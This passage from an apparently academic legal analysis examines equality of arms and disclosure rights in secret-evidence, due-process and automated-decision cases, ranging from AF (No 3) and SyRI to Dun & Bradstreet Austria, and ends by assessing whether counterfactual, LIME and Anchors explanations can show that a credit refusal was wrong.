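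Rules on legal costs can also breach equality of arms, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Coventry v. the United Kingdom* (2022). Neighbours had sued the owner of a motor-sports stadium over noise, and the judge ordered him to pay about £10,000 in damages. The neighbours' lawyers were working on a "no win, no fee" basis, and under the law at the time a losing defendant could have to pay their success fee and the cost of the neighbours' insurance against losing. For the first trial alone, ordinary costs were £307,642, the success fee £215,007 and the insurance about £305,000, and the stadium's owner and another defendant had to pay 60 per cent of the total. The success fee rose with the lawyers' risk of losing, so a defendant with a stronger case faced a larger bill if he lost. The court found that this scheme put an excessive and arbitrary burden on uninsured defendants,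 which disclosure would not have relieved.

### Secret evidence and special advocates

Courts have examined the alternatives to disclosure most closely in cases that rely on intelligence reports, where governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal. The government divided its evidence into open material, which the detainee saw, and closed material, which he and his own lawyers did not.

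The tribunal's judges and a special advocate read both the open and the closed material. The government's senior law officer appointed the advocate, a lawyer, to represent the detainee's interests. In closed sessions the advocate could question the government's witnesses, argue that the evidence was weak and press for more disclosure. But once he had seen the closed material, he could not communicate with the detainee without the tribunal's permission.

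In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed this system. The court accepted that a special advocate could usefully make up for some of the missing disclosure, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate instructions. It therefore required what lawyers call gist disclosure, which means the government must give the person the substance of the allegations but may withhold the underlying evidence and its sources. The court gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer with an alibi or an innocent explanation for being there without knowing who had reported him.

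The court applied this to nine detainees one by one.

| Detainees | What the government told them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Meetings with named suspects on stated dates, and purchases or documents that it identified | Specific enough to answer, so no breach |
| Two | Evidence that they had raised or moved money, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism | Breach |
| Two | General claims, mainly that they belonged to named extremist groups | Breach |

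The two men in the middle row knew a great deal about the case against them, including the movements of money, but not the one step in the argument that made the money incriminating. By this standard, a loan applicant who receives many accurate facts about herself still lacks sufficient information if the bank leaves out the fact that counted against her.

Gist disclosure works well for allegations about what somebody did. If a bank tells an applicant that a phone company reported an unpaid bill of £800 in March, she can disprove the report if it is wrong. Gist disclosure works much less well for statistical judgements. If her score is low because people with irregular incomes tend to default, she can't dispute that her income is irregular, and evidence about her own conduct can't disprove the correlation. She would need some way to test whether it holds for people like her.

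### Does disclosure matter if the case looks unanswerable?

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), often called *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the gist rule to control orders, which were restrictions on terrorism suspects that could come close to house arrest. The trial judge had said that the essence of the case against one man, AF, lay in the closed material and that AF did not know what it was. The judge still thought the procedure protected AF well enough, partly because of how the special advocates had handled the closed evidence. An earlier House of Lords ruling also seemed to allow a hearing with no gist if the secret evidence was so strong that nothing the suspect said could have made a difference.

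All nine judges allowed the appeals, and the case ended that exception. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought that with able judges and dedicated special advocates the old approach could have worked without much risk of unjust results, and accuracy was not his main reason. But the government had to show only reasonable suspicion, which may rest on facts the suspect could innocently explain, and he was not content to rely on a judge to tell such cases from those where the suspect had no answer. He added that suspects and their families would resent a punishment nobody explained, and that the public needed to see justice done instead of taking it on trust.

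Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he thought that Britain had to follow the Strasbourg ruling, which he considered wrong. He argued that experienced tribunals seldom see apparently irrefutable evidence refuted, and that no procedure can remove every risk of error. In his view, the saying that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted depends on the numbers, because a system that freed a thousand might not protect the public. He also observed that in most cases telling people the allegations does no harm, so the argument for a strict rule comes from cases that do not test it.

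His objection is strongest where disclosure could expose an informer, which lenders rarely have to worry about. But a refused loan is a much smaller harm than house arrest, and Lord Phillips limited his conclusion to people who face consequences at least as severe as those of a control order. The ruling therefore does not settle what a refused loan applicant is owed.

Special advocates were among the sharpest critics of their own role. Nine of the thirteen then serving told a parliamentary committee that the ban on communication seriously hampered them. Those who appeared in *AF (No 3)* adopted a High Court judge's account of what they could and could not do. Without instructions, an advocate can usually test whether evidence is reliable or consistent and suggest innocent interpretations, but he cannot supply the facts to support them, because only the client knows where he was or why he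 made a phone call. The government's lawyer replied that the Strasbourg court had underestimated how well special advocates could compensate for non-disclosure. The House was not persuaded, and Baroness Hale admitted that she had earlier been "far too sanguine" about fair hearings under this system.

The ban on contact is avoidable. In an older Canadian procedure, the lawyer could keep talking to the person and his own lawyers even after reading the secret file. That makes an accidental leak more likely, but it lets the lawyer ask the questions that matter. An expert who examines a bank's model for an applicant, but may not discuss it with her, would have the same handicap as a British special advocate.

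*AF (No 3)* also let the government choose between disclosing the gist and keeping the material secret without relying on it. If the government kept it secret, the judge would quash any order that depended on it. Baroness Hale had remarked in the earlier case that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, often find they can disclose more than they first thought. Under a rule like this, organisations will claim secrecy less readily, because they cannot rely on what they withhold.

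### When the judges see everything and the person sees nothing

Eight years later, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion. Václav Regner, a senior official at the Czech defence ministry, lost his security clearance because of an intelligence report. Czech law prevented the authorities and the courts from telling him even the substance of the report. He guessed that military intelligence was taking revenge because he had refused to cooperate with it. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court, which had read the report, told him that the report was unrelated to this refusal.

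The Strasbourg judges found no breach, by ten votes to seven. The majority relied on the independence of the Czech courts and their powers to read every document, order disclosure and examine the whole case, not only the points that Regner raised. They said that giving him at least a summary of the accusations would have been desirable, but they did not require it.

Five of the dissenters jointly argued that Regner had to conduct his defence "blind". Telling an official that the authorities suspect him of corruption, they wrote, would hardly reveal their methods or sources, and losing his clearance would alert a guilty man anyway. They did not accept that the judges' access to the file made up for his ignorance. They argued that a judge who looks for weaknesses in the government's case on the person's behalf becomes his advocate, and that the secret services decide what goes into the file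 the judge reads. The dissenters compared Regner with a British immigration officer who lost his clearance and learned during his case that the reason was a cousin's arrest for terrorism. The officer could respond to that, although much of the evidence stayed secret.

*Regner* is the best judicial support for the view that a fair procedure can be enough without sufficient information. But it relies on a reviewer with full access and the power to reverse the decision, and few people have such a reviewer when a company turns them down. The case is also a weak test because prosecutors charged Regner in 2011 over the award of defence contracts, and a court later convicted him. The majority cited the prosecution to explain why secrecy had been reasonable, but the dissenters pointed out that the harder question is what would happen to a falsely accused official.

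The court was stricter in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), about two Pakistani students whom Romania expelled on national security grounds. The authorities had told them little beyond which legal provisions they were accused of breaching. The court found that Romania had violated a separate rule on the expulsion of foreigners. How much a person is entitled to know thus depends partly on what they stand to lose and which right they can invoke.

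### The American route

American courts reach similar questions through due process. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits an agency stopped without first giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court said that judges should weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of it, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
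3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the safeguard.

The test works like a comparison of expected costs. Suppose a hearing costs an agency $300 and a wrongful cut-off costs the claimant $6,000. The hearing is worth holding if it prevents a mistake in more than 5 cases out of 100. The court did not do this arithmetic, and Dworkin's complaint that such a test leaves out the injustice of a wrong result still applies. But the comparison explains why Eldridge lost. The court thought written medical reports made errors fairly unlikely, and he could have a full hearing later and recover any benefits he had missed.

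But Eldridge had received a good deal of information. Before stopping the payments, the agency had to send him its tentative conclusion, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and he could see what it had relied on and reply in writing. The court refused him an earlier hearing, which would have been expensive, partly because he already had these cheaper safeguards. Someone who used the same test to support a bare refusal letter would be relying on the court's conclusion without the facts that supported it.

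Under the *Mathews* test, courts weigh the risk of error, so inequality between the two sides matters only if it leads to errors. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) it clearly could. Glen Ake, who had no money, faced the death penalty for murder and pleaded insanity. State psychiatrists had examined whether he was fit to stand trial, but none had assessed his state of mind at the time of the killings, so no expert could testify on the only real issue in his defence. The court applied the three *Mathews* factors and held that the state must give such a defendant access to a competent psychiatrist, as one of the "basic tools of an adequate defense". The ruling did not entitle him to choose his own psychiatrist, or to have everything a rich defendant could buy.

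Giving one side a lawyer can make a hearing less equal. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a South Carolina court had jailed Michael Turner for up to a year for not paying child support. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer. The Supreme Court decided, five to four, that the state did not automatically have to give him one. It reasoned that many parents who are owed support have no lawyer either, so giving one only to the debtor could make the proceedings less fair overall and wrongly deprive a family of money it needed.

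Turner still won his case, because the state had given him none of the cheaper substitutes for a lawyer. It should have told him that his ability to pay was the critical question, given him a form for his finances, let him respond to questions about them, and made an express finding that he could pay. These measures would have told Turner what mattered and shown the judge what he earned. The court left open what fairness requires when the government is owed the money, since the government is likely to have a lawyer or another skilled representative. Someone disputing a decision by a bank or a benefits agency is much closer to that situation than to Turner's, so the court's worry about giving only one side a lawyer is little reason to deny that person help.

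### Making the better-informed side prove its case

When a court lacks the evidence to settle a question, the side with the burden of proof loses. Moving that burden therefore changes who is harmed by missing information, even if nobody discloses anything. If the burden moves to the better-informed party, that party loses on the point if it withholds the evidence needed to prove its case. Courts can also move the burden to the less-informed party. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four Supreme Court justices said that an American citizen held by the military as an enemy combatant must know the factual basis for his detention and have a fair chance to rebut it. They added that a court could begin by presuming the government's evidence correct.

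The European Union's highest court considered a softer shift in the burden of proof in *Meister* (2012), case C-415/10. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same type of job at a German software company, which rejected her both times without an interview or reasons. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, but could not show it without knowing whom the company had hired. Under EU law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once a person establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The judges held that Meister had no right to see information about the other applicants. But a national court could count the employer's complete refusal to provide information as one fact supporting the presumption, along with others such as its failure to invite a suitably qualified applicant to an interview.

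Under Meister, a national court can treat an employer's silence as one fact among others and decide how much weight it deserves. This gives the employer a reason to disclose information, though it can be a weak one, without creating a right to the file. Meister herself lost when the case returned to Germany.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) takes a firmer approach. It replaces the 1985 law on liability for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI. Injured people must still normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. But a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that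 the product was defective. If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever it presumes is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rules also cover evidence that a layperson could not use. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, explains that judges must be able to order a company to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, where appropriate and proportionate. A company might therefore have to compile or organise its records instead of sending thousands of raw files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents.

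As of early December 2026, member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December, and earlier products stay under the old law. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Finland and Sweden had proposed thresholds easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because it generally forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Nobody yet knows how willingly judges will order disclosure or apply the presumptions.

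The directive would not help the loan applicant directly. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as a refused loan. Discrimination alone does not trigger liability either, so she would have to rely on other laws.

A similar rule for automated decisions would still apply to a bank that has no test results to disclose because it never ran any tests. If the bank had to prove that the score was sound for people like the applicant, it would lose without tests, so it would have a reason to run them. But the bank would choose how to run them, and it would still know more than the applicant when it presented the results. Someone independent would have to be able to judge whether the tests were good or just convenient for the bank.

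## How courts and statutes treat automated decisions

Some of the earliest rulings to apply equality of arms to software came from the Netherlands, in a dispute about nitrogen pollution. Nitrogen compounds from farms and traffic damage protected natural areas. A government programme let businesses release more of these compounds, on the assumption that total pollution would keep falling, and officials had to use software named AERIUS to calculate how much each project would add. Six farms near two protected peat bogs received permits under the programme. An environmental group challenged the permits before the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court.

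The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), usually called AERIUS I, upheld several objections. The judges observed that people who challenge a partly automated decision may not know the choices, data and assumptions behind it, which makes the system a "black box" to them and puts the parties in unequal positions in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish this information in full, in time and without waiting for a request, so that objectors could assess it, or have somebody else assess it, and dispute it with reasons.

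The programme predicted that nitrogen deposits would fall by 385 mol per hectare a year between 2012 and 2030. Only 75 of that came from its new measures to cut emissions, and the rest from existing policy and trends. But the amount of ammonia measured in the air had stopped falling around 2000, although calculated emissions kept going down. The provincial government said it had allowed for this, but the judges could not find out how from the documents, so the objection succeeded. The programme also included a safety margin, based on assumed economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year. It never stated the growth actually expected, so nobody could tell how big the margin was. The group also argued that 2.5 per cent might be too low, but it gave no support for this and lost on that point.

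AERIUS I comes close to information parity, but it concerned a model of air pollution, which officials can publish without exposing anyone's private records. Publishing everything also soon looked unmanageable. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that in AERIUS II (2018) the Raad van State distinguished the data an official enters for a particular decision from the standard dataset the program uses for every decision. The authority must make clear what choices it made about the data for the particular decision. It has to supply standard data only if a party says it needs them for its appeal, and the party should specify which data if it can. Applied to a bank, this rule would give a refused applicant an account of the income figure the bank entered for her, but she would have to ask for the records of past borrowers and know enough about the model to ask for the right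 ones.

A month later, on 17 August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court held in a case about the taxable value of a home that relevant electronic data count as "documents relating to the case". An authority must give such documents to the person and to the court unless there are compelling reasons for confidentiality. These Dutch duties rest largely on a public authority's general duties to give reasons and take care, which administrative law does not impose on a private bank.

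### A model that the judges could not see

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link official files and detect benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed the system to use 17 categories of data, such as tax and benefit records. If it flagged someone, officials could store a risk report for up to two years, and no law required them to tell that person. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them.

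The government told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts. For instance, it might detect that two people claimed benefits at separate addresses but lived together. Each indicator earned points, with more points for less probable facts, and anyone above a cut-off was a potential hit. But the government would not disclose the indicators or the model, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not check whether the government's description was true, and they found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. They also could not assess whether the system discriminated, which mattered because the government had used it only in "problem districts".

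The Hague District Court relied on the right to private life, not the right to a fair trial, in its ruling on the SyRI legislation. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could in principle link files to fight it, but found the safeguards too weak. The legislation therefore had no binding effect, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that the government did not appeal.

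The government was therefore able to keep its model secret, but it could no longer use the system. The House of Lords had offered a similar choice in *AF (No 3)*, where a government could withhold the substance of its case only if it stopped relying on it. SyRI is weaker evidence on whether an independent reviewer can make up for what the affected person doesn't know, because the reviewer in this case didn't know it either. The ruling also didn't establish whether any individual's risk report was wrong. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that under Dutch law, people challenge a decision about themselves in the administrative courts but must go to the civil courts to challenge the use of the system itself.

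### A refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what a private company owes an affected person is about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy.

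In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the law. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. CK then sued the city. The Vienna court had to work out exactly what she should receive, and it appointed an expert. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the expert's minimum list:

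- the personal data that the company used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that this information was true, so the company would have to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would cover at least 25 comparable cases and include the people's identities, according to Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was the advocate general, an adviser who proposes an answer before the EU's highest court rules.

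CK had good reason to want the assessment checked. The information the company sent her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, but the operator had acted on an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

In a made-up example, the company gives people values between 0 and 1 for age, job and address, and the operator requires a score of 0.60. CK has 0.9 for age, 0.8 for job and 0.3 for address. With equal weighting she scores 0.67 and gets the contract. If address really counts three times as much as each of the others, she scores 0.52 and doesn't. With the formula and her values from the expert's list, she could calculate this herself and see that equal weighting cannot explain the refusal.

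### Why a formula is not enough, and a changed input may be

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right instead of adopting the expert's list. People receive this information mainly so that they can use their other GDPR rights, to give their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do that if they don't understand why the company decided as it did. The GDPR also requires companies to communicate in a concise and intelligible form, so the Court held that sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

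The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation suits the judges' reasoning well because it is short, concerns her own data and needs no mathematics. In the made-up example, the company might write that she would have got the contract if her address had scored 0.5 instead of 0.3, which would have raised her total to 0.64. She would learn that her address decided the result, and she could argue that it is a poor reason to refuse someone a phone contract.

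But she would not learn that her address counted three times as much as her job. She also couldn't tell whether the statement was true, which matters because the company had already sent her an account that did not fit the decision. The court's wording doesn't specify who picks the change. If the company does, it can pick one that makes the decision look sensible. If CK could choose the changes, the explanation would become something like counterfactual testing, and the company would find it much harder to maintain a false account.

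The court addressed the contradiction in CK's case. If the company had failed to send her the profile that the operator received, she was entitled to that profile. If the two results really differed, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the one the operator used. This helps people whose explanation visibly conflicts with the decision, but a person who receives a false explanation consistent with the refusal would see no contradiction to challenge.

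Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter test, under which the information should be complete enough for the person to verify it and to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The court's answer does not include this test. It treated the accuracy of CK's personal data as a matter for a separate right of access and did not say how she could check the explanation itself. The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation must be true, so a court could still develop them into a right to verify.

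Like the judges, he thought companies need not disclose technical details of an algorithm that a layperson could not follow, though they should describe the criteria and their weighting. This is a questionable reason to withhold a formula from someone who has help. CK may not understand the formula, but an expert, a consumer group or an AI advocate acting for her might, and could use it as evidence. The Raad van State had allowed for this when it required information that objectors could ask others to assess for them.

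### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a member state can't decide in advance, for every case, how to balance secrecy against access. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

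This stops the company from judging its own claim to secrecy, much as the Strasbourg rule stops prosecutors from deciding alone what to withhold. It also lets the authority compare the company's explanation with the real model. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since the duty to explain does not cover the technical details that companies most want to protect. He may be right, but one reason is that the duty gives people fairly little to check.

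An authority that examines a secret model, like a special advocate, cannot supply facts that only the affected person knows. The court's scheme accounts for this because CK keeps her right to access her own data whether or not the formula is disclosed.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* therefore supports the view that affected people need sufficient information. The court rejected a right to equal information when it declined to require disclosure of the formula and the comparison cases. It also rejected the idea that a hearing is enough, because it tied the right to contest to an explanation that the person can understand. But the company writes that explanation and initially decides what is enough, and a person who disputes it must go to an authority or a court. CK won her first ruling, over a contract worth €120 a year, in October 2019. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025,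 and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### When the company that scores is not the one that refuses

CK could demand an explanation from the credit agency partly because of an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Before that ruling, a bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision, and the credit agency could say that it had only supplied a number. The bank usually could not explain the number, and the agency claimed it had no duty to.

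The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A refused applicant can then question the organisation that knows how the score was calculated. But a bank that uses the score as one of several considerations may not draw on it "strongly" enough to fall under the ruling, and the applicant can't easily tell how much weight the bank gave it.

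### Self-learning systems and digital evidence

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice considered an EU law that lets governments screen air passengers for terrorism and serious crime by comparing their booking data with criteria set in advance. The court held that because the criteria must be set in advance, governments can't use machine-learning systems that change them without human review. Such a system might flag a passenger for reasons nobody could reconstruct, which would leave the passenger without an effective remedy in court.

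Under the same ruling, a flagged passenger who hasn't yet sued must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, but need not see the criteria themselves. Once the case reaches a court, the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the program, unless state security is at risk. This is the strongest right to see a model in the EU cases discussed here. Unlike the CK ruling, this ruling distinguishes between deciding whether to object and having to prove the objection. But the passenger gets the fuller information only by suing, and screening for terrorism is more serious than the phone contract in CK.

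Verboeket and van den Brink report that a recent Dutch law on some government data-sharing partnerships forbids algorithms whose results nobody can trace or verify, and requires a person to check the results of an automated analysis. Such a rule prevents some unexplainable decisions instead of trying to repair them afterwards.

The European Court of Human Rights has approached this question through criminal evidence. *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) concerned executives of Kaupþing, a bank that failed in 2008. Investigators had seized a huge number of electronic files and used a search program to pick out the relevant ones. The defendants complained that they had no access to the whole collection. This did not greatly trouble the court, because the prosecution had not read most of the files either and so had little advantage. The court was more concerned about the searches,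 and thought the defence should in principle have been able to have its own carried out for evidence that might help. It found no breach on this point because the defendants had never formally asked an Icelandic court to order such searches.

The advantage in that case came as much from choosing the question as from holding the files. The bank that ran twenty tests and presented only twelve had the same advantage over the loan applicant.

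*Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a teacher whom a Turkish court had convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, a messaging app that the Turkish courts linked to the group blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. The intelligence service had obtained the app's data, and the teacher asked for the raw data and an independent examination of them. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair because the Turkish courts gave no reasons for withholding the raw data and did not answer his request for an examination, so he had no genuine chance to challenge the evidence. It did not say that defendants must always receive the raw data. An independent examination can thus make up for some lack of access, but a defendant who is refused both cannot effectively challenge the evidence.

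### Three American cases

American courts have considered similar facts under due process, without a general right to an explanation like the GDPR's. The claimants in these cases had access to very different information.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated him a high risk. Loomis could see the scores, his questionnaire answers and the criminal record the program had used. Neither he nor the judge could see how the program weighted the factors, because the company kept that as a trade secret.

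The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check whether the answers and the record were correct and could argue that the score did not fit him. The trial judge had also said that the score made no difference to the sentence. The Supreme Court required future reports to carry written warnings that, among other things, the method was secret and some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. It also said that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but remarked that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

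The Loomis ruling treats access to one's own input data as nearly enough. That works when the error is a false entry, but not when the entries are all correct and the program misjudges the defendant because of how it combines them. The warnings tell judges to be careful but give them no way to know when the score is wrong.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge thought this kind of checking was essential. The district did not verify the scores it bought, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access to the program than any individual teacher would. Correcting a mistake was also difficult because the district would have had to recalculate everyone's scores, which could have changed other teachers' results.

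The judge did not think the teachers were entitled to the company's trade secrets, but if the district couldn't let them check the scores, it might have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The Dutch government faced much the same choice over SyRI. The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the parties settled a few months later, when the district agreed not to end contracts on the basis of scores that teachers could not verify. As the decision of one trial judge, the ruling may persuade other courts but does not bind them.

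Claimants got the most information in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action in Idaho. The state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell sharply without a useful explanation. The state first called the formula a trade secret, but a judge ordered the state to disclose it. The claimants' experts could then examine how the state had built it. According to the claimants' lawyers, the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records as incomplete or implausible and based the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge found the formula so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of due process.

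The Idaho claimants needed the formula and the data behind it because they were challenging the quality of the tool, and an explanation of a single budget could not have shown that the underlying records were bad. The Houston teachers succeeded as far as they did by showing that nobody could check the scores, which is easier to prove from outside. The cases also involved very different stakes and kinds of tool, so they don't establish a general rule about how much access a challenger needs to win.

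### The statutes

Three laws in Europe now give people specific rights against automated decisions, but each has limits that affect how useful it is to someone like the loan applicant.

| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to state their view and to contest the decision |
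| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, if they significantly affect the person | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to state their view, human intervention and a way to contest it |

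The GDPR generally prohibits such automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Netherlands has a broad legal exception for automated government decisions that do not involve profiling, provided the authority takes suitable protective measures. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed instead of prohibiting them in general. The new wording would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Affected people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Companies would find it easier to automate refusals, so more people would depend on how well those rights work.

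In February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with looser provisions from the 2025 Act. They generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, and keep the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the EU judges derived the right to an explanation from the purpose of Article 22. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, so British lenders may owe more or less "information about the decision" than EU lenders do.

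Article 86 of the AI Act can help people the GDPR does not cover, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision using an AI system's output. It covers credit scoring, but applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Act's original timetable, it took effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

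The Act's list of high-risk systems also has gaps. In *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (Zußner, 2026), lawyers from several countries discuss an invented case in which an algorithm flags a man named Capone for benefit fraud. The government demands its money back because he can't prove that he was unemployed. Leonardo Parona, who writes on EU law, thinks that Article 86 would not apply, because the system only alerts officials, who then look into the case, and because the Act makes an exception for fraud detection. The second reason is debatable, since the exception appears in the entry on credit scoring, while a separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. The first reason is harder to dispute and could take many screening tools outside the Act.

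The contributors to the same comparison disagree more about proof than about explanations. Zußner finds no right to the source code in Austria, but a campaign group could request the logic behind the alerts and figures on how many citizens and non-citizens the system had flagged, which might reveal discrimination that no single file would show. The contributor on China thinks the government would have to prove in court that the system did not discriminate, and would need to disclose its parameters to do so. The contributors on Germany expect Capone to lose the repayment case even if the algorithm was biased, because he has to prove that he was entitled to the money, and showing that officials check foreigners more often doesn't prove that he was unemployed.

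## Which information can show that a decision is wrong

Capone's difficulty with proof is general, because evidence can show that a system is faulty without showing that it was wrong about a particular person.

### Four levels of error

The bank's rule is to lend when the applicant's true chance of repaying, p(x), exceeds a threshold τ. But the bank has to decide using p̂(x̃), the model's estimate from the details on file, so a refusal can break that rule if the file or the model is wrong. Even if both are right, the applicant might still have repaid.

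Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels to the epistemic and normative errors described earlier. Both concern people who closely resemble the applicant on the details the model uses.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact have repaid | Relevant facts that the model leaves out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details justify a loan under the bank's rule | A false entry in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
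| "Somewhere contestability" | The decision for her or someone very like her is wrong | Counterfactual explanations and Anchors |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The estimate for her or someone very like her is off | LIME |

If an applicant's file is accurate and the bank is wrong about her, the model makes at least one error near her case, because her own case counts as nearby. But an error near her case doesn't show that the bank is wrong about her. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so such an error gives the bank little reason to reverse her refusal.

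### Why common explanations fall short

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors all describe how a model behaves around one person's case without examining its internal workings. LIME makes many small changes to the person's details, records the scores and fits a simple formula to them, which shows whether each detail raises or lowers the score. Anchors looks for a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, such as a long loan combined with a low current-account balance.

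A model's decisions can clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 past borrowers. It refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382, although asking for more money should not help. They had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right about only 68 per cent of the test cases, when approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent. The example doesn't show how often a careful bank's model produces such a clash.

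The clash would not be enough to overturn the refusal, as a simple case adapted from their counterexamples shows. Suppose savings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the only relevant detail, and a person's true chance of repaying equals their savings figure. The threshold is 0.50. The model doubles the figure for people below 0.50 and subtracts twice the figure from 2 for everyone else.

An applicant with savings of 0.20 gets a score of 0.40, and the bank refuses him. A counterfactual explanation tells him that savings of 0.26 would have raised his score to 0.52 and got him approved. He objects, rightly, that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But the bank was correct to refuse him. Its error is that it would approve someone with savings of 0.26, whose true chance is 0.26 and who should also be refused.

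The same model gives a customer with savings of 0.60 a score of 0.80. LIME would correctly show that more savings would lower her score. That behavior is absurd, but the bank was still right to approve her and everyone with savings close to hers. Anchors would show that the model approves everybody with savings between 0.25 and 0.75. This rule wrongly includes people below 0.50, but that error does not affect her either.

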